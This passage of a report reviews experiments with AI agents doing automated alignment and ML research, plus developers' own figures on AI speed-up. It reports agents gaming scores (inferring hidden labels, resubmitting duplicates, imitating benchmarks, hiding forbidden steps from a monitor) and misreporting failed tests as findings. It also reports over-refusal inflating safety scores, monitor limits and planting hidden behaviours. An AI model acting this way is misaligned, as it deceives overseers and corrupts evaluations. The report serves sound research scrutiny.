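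On the much larger ImageNet collection, only two of the agent's 18 hypotheses improved the network. Accuracy rose from 77.65% to 77.91%, and the improved network had 20% more weights. In its notes, the agent kept recommending a "fundamentally different operator family", but it would then propose another small variation on the current best design.

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to the rule for keeping changes. Under that rule, the agent can't return to an abandoned design or combine two changes that fail separately, so the search heads for the nearest local optimum. Some of the caution came from the agent itself, which made only safe proposals for a while after each bold one failed. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from a single run with no human researcher for comparison, so nobody knows whether a person would have got stuck in the same place.

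Other experiments suggest that changing how a search is organised can help. Liu, An and colleagues used 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model of September 2026, and gave each copy a profile in a different field, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. At each step, the copy with the highest value of

$$A_i = \bar r_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\log \sum_k N_k}{N_i}}$$

proposed the next experiment. Here $\bar r_i$ is how much copy $i$'s proposals have recently improved on the best design, $N_i$ counts its turns, with older turns counting for less, and $c$ sets how much the search favours copies that have had few chances. If the counts add up to 40, a copy with a count of 10 gets a bonus of $0.6c$ and a copy with a count of 1 gets $1.9c$. A copy with a few bad results therefore gets another turn eventually.

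This team's best design, the 68th of 80 proposals, scored 1.04 on the combined measure of improvement. Without the profiles, the best score was 0.54, and the search made no progress after the 22nd proposal. The best score was 0.56 when the copies lost their private notes between turns, and 0.76 when they simply took turns. These differences are large, but they come from comparing single runs, and one lucky idea can greatly raise a run's score.

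A conventional search program can also take over when the language model stops producing new ideas. In the experiments by Jeong and colleagues, described earlier, the language model's best network beat the published results on 10 of 17 tasks before the conventional search began. The search added only one more win, but it also improved many of the networks that were already ahead. It cut the average error from 14.1% to 13.1% on the seven tasks where the model had not been told what the data were about. The model identified the subject of only one of those seven, so it probably wasn't recalling a known solution for each.

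Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, give the language model a smaller role. Their program cuts existing code into reusable modules and represents each network as a tree of them. An algorithm that favours variety chooses roughly where to change the tree, and the language model fills in the details. They hope this will lead the search to designs that a language model would not produce by itself. According to Liu, An and colleagues, AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design (Pepe and colleagues, 2026) get variety by pooling designs from agents that search independently.

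### Questions without a score

In all of these experiments, people chose the question and a program could score the answer. The same is true of most tests of AI research ability. RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, gives agents and human experts seven machine-learning engineering problems to attempt under time limits, and programs score the results. Later successes such as AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs, also depend on automatic scoring. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argue that such tests leave out much of what researchers do, including choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question and recognising when to start again.

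The experiment used the research questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received one of the questions, six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credit for GPUs. It had full access to the web but could not look up the answer, because nobody had published it. The researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

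The agents did all the engineering without human help. Both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Reviewers criticized poorly chosen data and experiments, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and writing that made it hard to see what mattered.

Both agents started well, with ideas close to those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, and dropped the ideas when the tests failed. They then presented the failures as findings, although the tests were too small to show much. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with time left and more than half of their model budget unspent.

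The agents had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times. None of the reviews recommended acceptance, and many raised the same objections that the human reviewers raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats to the text instead of changing the research, so poor feedback wasn't the main problem. Similarly, the Dublin agent wrote that it should try something fundamentally different but didn't do so.

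Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months answering the question in their own way, so they may have been hard on other approaches. But the AI reviews also rejected every draft, so bias among the human reviewers is unlikely to explain the result. Kirgis and colleagues considered ordinary anonymous review as an alternative, but its verdicts vary widely. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that get in.

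Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all of the same failures, so the cause was probably not one company's model or tools. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, though, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer ones. Nobody has yet given the same agents the same question with and without a score to aim for, which would be the most informative comparison.

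The failures matter for safety research because safety researchers are often looking for problems they hope not to find. If an agent tests whether a model deceives people, uses too few cases and finds no deception, its paper will look like good news.

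## Experiments: automated safety research on measurable targets

An agent can't as easily present a weak result as a strong one if a separate program scores the work. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 tested how well Claude agents do on safety questions scored this way. The agents searched for training methods that raise a score, and their best methods scored higher than those of human researchers.

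### A weak teacher and a strong student

In weak-to-strong experiments, a small, weak model (the teacher) stands in for people who have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model (the student) trains on those labels. The student may learn the teacher's mistakes, or it may use what it learned in earlier training and become more accurate than the teacher.

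Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far the student gets. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, gives the formula as

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}},$$

where "weak" is the teacher's performance and "ceiling" is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 19.4/20, or 0.97, and one that reaches 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23. A student that copies its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, scores 0. If it does worse than its teacher, its PGR is negative.

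In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The student had to predict which of two chatbot answers was better. The teacher had half a billion weights and the student four billion, so each training run took less than two hours. The agents couldn't see the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR. They shared their findings on a forum and could copy each other's code.

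Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

Several differences favoured the agents. If the two authors worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' time. They also kept to existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. And the agents could check their scores as often as they liked, so Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set was essentially a validation set (data for choosing between methods). The 0.97 is therefore partly due to luck, since it was the best of many tries.

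Most of the agents' ideas were simple. One method first trained the student on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them, and scored 0.68. Another scored 0.75 by keeping only the half of the teacher's labels that best fitted how the strong model already grouped the examples internally. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took them far less time than it would have taken to propose such solutions. This supports Leike's claim that evaluating research is easier than producing it, at least for research with a numerical result. Wen and colleagues expect this to change if agents keep optimising only for the score, because the ideas may become too strange for people to verify.

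People helped by giving each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR almost three times the human one but well below 0.97. More detailed instructions did harm, because agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps couldn't run a small test of an idea before committing to the full experiment.

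### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and coding, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. They allowed changes to settings but not methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best idea had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding result was double the human baseline. The other idea reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. It relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much worse for code.

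A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, improved the score by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary says the trial tested the agents' most effective method, but the technical report says it tested a method that scored 0.78 and estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong. If the technical report is right, nobody has published a production test of the method that scored 0.97.

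The failed method works only if the strong model has fairly clear preferences before training, and its preferences on the production data were too weak. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured those preferences poorly, since they tried only one simple way of asking the model. The Decoder gave the failed transfer as much prominence as the agents' success. A single trial isn't enough to conclude that such methods generally fail on large models, but the agents did their research on a model with four billion parameters, and gains from small models often shrink or disappear at larger scales, as the architecture searches showed.

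### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents trained many copies of a model with different random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest, or used the server's replies to infer some of the hidden labels.

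Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very low, around ten in hundreds of hours of research. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully. Mathematics and coding were so easy to game that the researchers used only chat preferences for the main search.

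Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries, so they don't account for the 0.97. But some shortcuts on mathematics and coding also worked on the harder problems that the researchers had set aside for testing, so testing on those problems did not expose them.

Asking agents not to cheat isn't enough either. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents machine-learning tasks that contain an optional shortcut, and compares their public score with a held-out one. Instructing agents not to cheat lowered the average cheating rate by only 6.2 percentage points, leaving it above 50%.

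### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026, studied problems closer to developers' ordinary safety work and used scoring that was harder to game. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's blog version is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's more modest title fits the evidence better. The agents worked on ten failures, one at a time, in open models with two to seven billion weights. For each failure, they optimised three to five benchmarks and never saw a further one.

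| Failure | What the model does | What the hidden benchmark uses |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Repeated pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | A new kind of disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in the data it processes | Tasks that involve tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | Text adventure games the agents had not optimised on |
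| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a source doesn't support | Checks of summaries |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | Cases under European data protection law |
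| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | Choices between reward and ethics in a game |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

For each failure, the research went as follows:

1. Four agents survey the published methods and write a shared guide to them.
2. Five other agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, start work in parallel. Each reads the guide and the results so far, picks a method, and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
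3. A monitoring model reads the code and rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. Another monitor checks that the paper matches the code.
4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model, and the result goes onto a leaderboard that all five agents can read.

The agents repeated steps 2 to 5 for up to 48 hours, or until the score stopped improving. They typically tried about 150 methods.

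### The score and the capability check

The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap to perfection that a method closes. A model that goes from 60% to 90% has closed three quarters of its gap, or 0.75. This resembles PGR, with the untrained model in place of the weak teacher and a perfect score in place of the ceiling. If $c_1, \dots, c_k$ are the shares closed on $k$ benchmarks, the agents try to maximise their geometric mean,

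$$G = (c_1 c_2 \cdots c_k)^{1/k},$$

with $G = 0$ if the model fails to improve on any benchmark.

If a method closes 0.8 of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 0.53 but the geometric mean is 0. The geometric mean also penalises uneven gains when every benchmark improves. Shares of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.36. An agent therefore can't score well by exploiting the quirks of one benchmark.

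The evaluator also has to reject methods that make a model safer by making it less capable. It tests each model on 300 multiple-choice questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions. A method fails if its model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lies entirely below the untrained model's.

Chen and colleagues say this check misses drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. For a score near 70% on 200 questions, the interval extends about six points either way, so a model can lose almost 13 points before the two intervals separate.

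The loss of performance people will accept, $\varepsilon$ in the terms of constrained search, was therefore about 12 points. Instruction-following got worse in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The winning method for reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by ten points. None of these drops was large enough to fail the check, but a decline in instruction-following in all ten models would be unlikely by chance. Halving the width of the intervals would take about four times as many questions.

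### Results on tests the agents did not optimise

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the safety gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. This is much stronger evidence than a high score on the benchmarks the agents optimised. However, the hidden benchmark always tests the same mechanism as the others. For deception, that mechanism is lying under pressure, so the results don't show whether a model will also refuse to lie when someone tells it to.

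Chen and colleagues next used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tested the chosen ones in two more ways. The first test used Petri, an open-source auditing tool. An AI auditor invents a scenario and tries to provoke the bad behaviour over one, three or five turns, and a judge rates the model's worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The agents' methods lowered the ratings for almost every failure and conversation length. In the second test, the methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though none of these can have had more than about 33 billion weights.

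The audits are a useful check because nobody had used them to select the methods. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge, and Claude models also did the research and monitored it, so any blind spot they share would affect every stage.

For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods lower on the leaderboard, but only those that had passed the capability check and scored above zero.

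| Method's place on the leaderboard | Audit rating for deception | Audit rating for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard made the models much safer than those at the bottom, but methods at the top brought little or no further improvement. The benchmarks may have provided no more useful signal, or models this small may already have been nearly as safe as they could get. Four methods per failure are too few to distinguish these explanations or to rule out a slow improvement. Higher benchmark scores also don't guarantee a safer model, since the bottom-ranked method for reducing deception raised the scores slightly but made the model less safe in the audit.

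### What happens with a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues repeated the work on prompt injection with only one benchmark as the target. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third, where the figure was −11.9%.

A later, larger version of the experiment targeted jailbreaks, with three teams of eight agents. Each team optimised a different benchmark, and its typical agent closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on that benchmark, depending on the team. On benchmarks the team had not seen, the winning methods made almost no difference on average.

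Models could also score higher on single benchmarks by refusing more requests of every kind. On one benchmark, the methods that the researchers rejected for refusing too much closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods they accepted. One model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum for acceptance was 58%. These results are the study's clearest evidence that the choice of measure matters at least as much as the search, because the agents and the procedure were otherwise much the same.

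### Ten failures at once

To test whether fixing one failure would make another worse, Chen and colleagues had 12 agents spend a week on a 32-billion-parameter model, and another 12 on a 72-billion-parameter one, with a score that combined all ten safety problems. The ten differed somewhat from those in the main study and included self-harm and child safety. The score used Petri's ratings instead of benchmarks.

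The score is the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed on the problems that improved, multiplied by the share of problems that improved. A plain geometric mean would have been too harsh, because one unimproved problem out of ten would reduce the score to zero. Closing 40% of the gap on each of five problems and none on the other five scores $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, the same as closing 20% on all ten.

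The average audit rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger one. The ten problems were fairly compatible, since many methods improved all of them together. Safety did conflict with helpfulness. On the 32-billion-weight model, the best method that passed every check scored 21.6 out of 100, while the best rejected method scored 48.0. The rejected method was safer on nine of the ten problems, but it refused too many harmless requests. Over-refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections.

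The winner also refused slightly more often than the untrained model, and the increase was only just within the check's allowance for noise. This should be expected from constrained search, which tends to push designs to the limit of what people allow. If Chen and colleagues had not limited refusals, the agents would have delivered a much less useful model with more than twice the score.

### A nearly finished frontier model

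In the most ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received some initial alignment training, but not most of Anthropic's usual process. Sonnet 5 could change only the training data. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

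Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. That comparison overstates the agent's advantage, because the production procedure must address far more than ten failures. The agent also optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, so some of the gain may be specific to that audit. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Even so, the trial is more encouraging than the one on Claude Sonnet 4, because the agent did its research directly on the large model and didn't need a method from a small model to carry over.

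### The comparison with human researchers

For the human comparison, 28 researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. They had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea. They could use AI assistants to search for papers and write up the proposal, but not to come up with the idea itself. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

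The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results and could not revise them. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it benefits from luck as well as practice. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either failed the capability check or scored zero or below, though a couple of rounds of debugging might have fixed some of them.

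Anthropic's figures for deception also need careful reading. The agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, and the human ideas closed 20%. But the human figure is an average over six researchers, and Anthropic says in the same summary that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Both used the same core idea of training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without it. The agents' method probably did better mostly because they refined the idea over many trials.

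Chen and colleagues agree that this isn't a direct comparison, but they take it as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, not counting GPUs, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

The study also tested whether agents do better when they start from a human idea. Thirty runs that started from one did about as well as thirty that didn't. Every run began with a survey of published research, however, so this result doesn't show that human ideas are useless. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a run without internet access, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they ran each version only once.

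### What the researchers changed to prevent gaming

Agents in the ten-failure study submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, so they could not adjust answers one by one. The operating system blocked their access to the hidden benchmark. Agents also had to describe each method before seeing its result, which stopped them from inventing a justification afterwards.

After the runs, a monitor searched the records of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it had written training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it had tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was a method the study reported as its best.

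The changes seem to have worked well, but the 2.4% rate includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. The monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, and it relied heavily on agents writing down what they were doing. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, but warns that this may not hold for future models. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) gives a reason for doubt. It tested whether current research agents can locate the hacks in a piece of work, and found that they aren't good enough at it.

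### Working out afterwards what the agents did

Even honest runs are hard to check, because they produce so much material. Other researchers recently had teams of four to six Claude agents work on alignment tasks, typically for about 16 hours. Each run produced a couple of hundred submissions, and the language became harder to follow as the run went on. The researchers found that people who read the logs often formed a wrong impression, partly because they asked an AI to look for what they already expected.

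In one run, agents had to teach a model some artificial concepts without making it incoherent. The score rose steadily, and a researcher who knew the task well judged that all the agents had stayed focused. The team then copied an agent's conversation partway through the run and asked the copy what it was trying to do. One agent turned out to have spent more than ten submissions on near-duplicates, hoping for a lucky score, and said it would have stopped much sooner without the competition.

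Another run went badly from the start. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post, and AI judges scored each draft. The same text could get 3.0 one time and 5.75 another, so the agents kept resubmitting it. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. People altered the scoring and told the agents to try something new, but the agents went back to resubmitting, still following their original instructions to maximise the score.

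The most productive run had a broken target, and the agents reached the top score almost at once. Their task was to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so that the behaviour would survive further training. Once they could no longer improve their score, they designed harder tests for themselves and found a method that worked. A second run with the same task went similarly.

Three tasks are too few to show that agents do better research without a score to optimise. The blog-post task also told agents which conclusion to argue for, which may have encouraged them to cut corners. But repeat runs produced the same strategies and failures, so the behaviour probably wasn't due to chance. This consistency also suggests that repeat runs could be used to find out how a target goes wrong before anyone relies on it.

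### What people still supplied

In the Anthropic studies, agents searched for methods with little human help. They read the literature, proposed ideas, wrote code, ran experiments and improved on the results. People chose the problems and decided how to measure success.

Setting up the ten-failure study took Chen and colleagues a lot of work. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its examples and 25 responses from a model. They checked that the labels were right, that the benchmark measured something the others didn't, and that the model was misbehaving and not just confused by the question. With at least four benchmarks for each of the ten failures, this comes to roughly a thousand examples or more. They also had to choose models that still had room to improve, and set limits on side effects.

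Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Agents can also help design evaluations, but *Aligning Autoresearch*, a study of how people direct agents that create benchmarks, found that people still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with the ideas. Anthropic itself says the weak-to-strong problem was "unusually well-suited to automation" because it had a single objective measure of success. Bowkis and colleagues argue that success on such problems may mislead developers about the rest of safety research.

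Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or too rare to measure easily. The benchmarks in the ten-failure study had about 200 examples on average, and a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers would show up in only about 2% of tests that size. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days. If each trial took two days, five agents would finish 15 trials in six days, a tenth of the number they typically ran for each failure. Chen and colleagues therefore expect automated alignment research could keep advancing but fall behind capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

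## Observation: what AI developers report about their own research

Most of the experiments so far used small models or isolated problems. AI developers also publish figures on their own research, which cover real work on the largest models and reflect things that experiments leave out, such as the time people spend correcting an agent or waiting for a training run. But developers measure themselves, each defines its measures differently, and none has a control group. Anthropic, for example, was growing fast while its staff took up AI tools, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to disclose.

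### AlphaEvolve

Some of the clearest gains come from narrow problems whose solutions a program can score. Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that searches over programs, in May 2025. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs any version and returns a score. AlphaEvolve takes high-scoring versions from a database and prompts Gemini language models to modify their code. The evaluator runs each changed program, often with quick tests first to drop bad ones, and AlphaEvolve adds the results to the database for the next round.

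Google used AlphaEvolve to find a short formula for choosing which machine in its data centres gets each job. A machine that runs out of memory may still have idle processors, which no further job can use. AlphaEvolve developed the formula using a simulator and records of past workloads. Google DeepMind says the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Engineers measured this after putting the formula into use, so the figure doesn't depend on the simulator's accuracy.

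AlphaEvolve also made one of the small matrix-multiplication programs used in Gemini's training 23% faster on average, which cut total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the program took up only about 5% of training time, so even eliminating its running time would have saved only about 5%. Novikov and colleagues (2025), in the technical paper on AlphaEvolve, call such gains moderate and say that the feedback loop through which the system helps improve its next version takes months.

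Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner later tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. It was also good at finding loopholes in evaluators, such as too much tolerance for approximate answers, so the mathematicians had to write their evaluators carefully. The Anthropic alignment studies found the same weakness, but it appeared here even though the target in mathematics can be stated exactly.

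### What Anthropic measures

Anthropic has published more figures of this kind than other developers, and three of them seem to conflict. The first is the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level at which Claude "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

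Anthropic derived these shares from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models for the ratings. The index therefore depends on how well a model can judge from written records who did the work. A task can also count as AI-led without being finished any faster, if the supervisor spends as long checking it as a person would have spent doing it.

Anthropic also gives each new Claude model the same test. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

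Anthropic warns in a footnote against reading this as a real-world training speed-up, because the size of the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. The models all started from the same code, so comparing them is still informative and shows great progress at a well-specified task. But production training code has already had years of expert attention, so it has much less inefficiency left to find.

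Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic described its research as a whole as significantly faster because of AI, but did not yet believe it was twice as fast as it would be without AI.

### How all three can be true

The three figures measure different things, and Amdahl's law connects them. Suppose AI makes the 26% of work that it leads 10 times as fast and the 64% on which it collaborates 1.5 times as fast, and doesn't affect the remaining 10%. (Only the shares come from Anthropic.) The whole job then goes $1/(0.026+0.427+0.1) \approx 1.8$ times as fast. If AI made the work it leads 52 times as fast instead of 10, the overall speedup would rise only to about 1.9 times.

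People cause much of the delay that remains in AI-assisted work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that, in Anthropic's study of its own workforce, AI agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Doubling the model's speed would therefore shorten these sessions by only about 10%, while instant human replies would shorten them by about 80%. The share of interactive sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Anthropic also says human code review has become a bottleneck.

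The volume of code overstates progress for the same reason. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the company's stock-market filing gives a third-quarter average of more than 45 times the 2024 level. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but nothing else the company has reported suggests that research sped up fivefold in three months.

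Claude is also weaker at deciding what to do next than at doing it. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction in an investigation, and asked various models what they would have done. A Claude judge that knew how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of five months earlier. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Such a model can be useful for a second opinion, but these results don't support letting it choose the direction of research.

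### An outside assessment

In November 2026, METR published the first detailed outside estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic. Its staff had worked at the company from August to October, with access to internal data, interviews and results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the estimate very uncertain and that the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

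METR's main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it.

METR's estimate and Anthropic's August statement use different baselines, so they need not conflict. Anthropic compared its pace with what it would be without AI, and METR compared it with the past. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without that extra help it would be 1.2 times the old pace, so AI has multiplied it by $2/1.2 \approx 1.7$. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speedup gives an AI multiplier of 1.2 to 2.1. These figures leave out any help AI was already giving before October 2025, so the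 full effect is somewhat larger.

The pace may also have risen since August. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, thezvi notes that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its technical report on Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks earlier, and about 1.7 times in a later report on a Haiku model. METR's figure is higher partly because it includes unreleased models. thezvi also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

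There are good reasons to be cautious about the doubling. The index consists of easily checked tasks, so it may overstate the improvement in models' broader abilities, and the years used for comparison may have been unusually slow. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

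Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR discloses this at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. The concern is reasonable, and it means that the best evidence on this subject may stay private for as long as it would be useful.

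Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR called this very weak evidence, because people answered quickly in informal polls and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR had objected to Anthropic's use of surveys before, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the company's February Risk Report, where it cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. In the same review, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research a great deal before it automates all of it.

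### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

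The claim is compatible with the interventions because OpenAI's definition assumes human direction. But a success that needed a person's help is different from one that didn't, and the time that help takes varies. If a person steps in once for five minutes during an eight-hour task, the agent has saved nearly a day of work. If the agent needs a person to notice that its approach is wrong, someone with enough expertise has to watch the whole time. The percentage alone doesn't distinguish between these cases. It also can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%, which is a share of all research and development rather than of successful tasks.

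Outside measurements of OpenAI's models also have problems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026, METR published three values for GPT-5.6 Sol because the estimate depended on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR described the results as not robust.

The way evaluators score cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model tries 100 tasks that take people eight hours each. It solves 40 honestly, fails 40 and cheats on 20. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluators drop those attempts. Its time horizon is then below, above or exactly eight hours, respectively. Counting cheating as failure measures the work people can use. Dropping those attempts assumes that the model would have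 done as well on those tasks as on the others if it had tried honestly. Reward hacking therefore makes it harder to judge how capable a model is, as well as how safe.

### Reporting safety research separately

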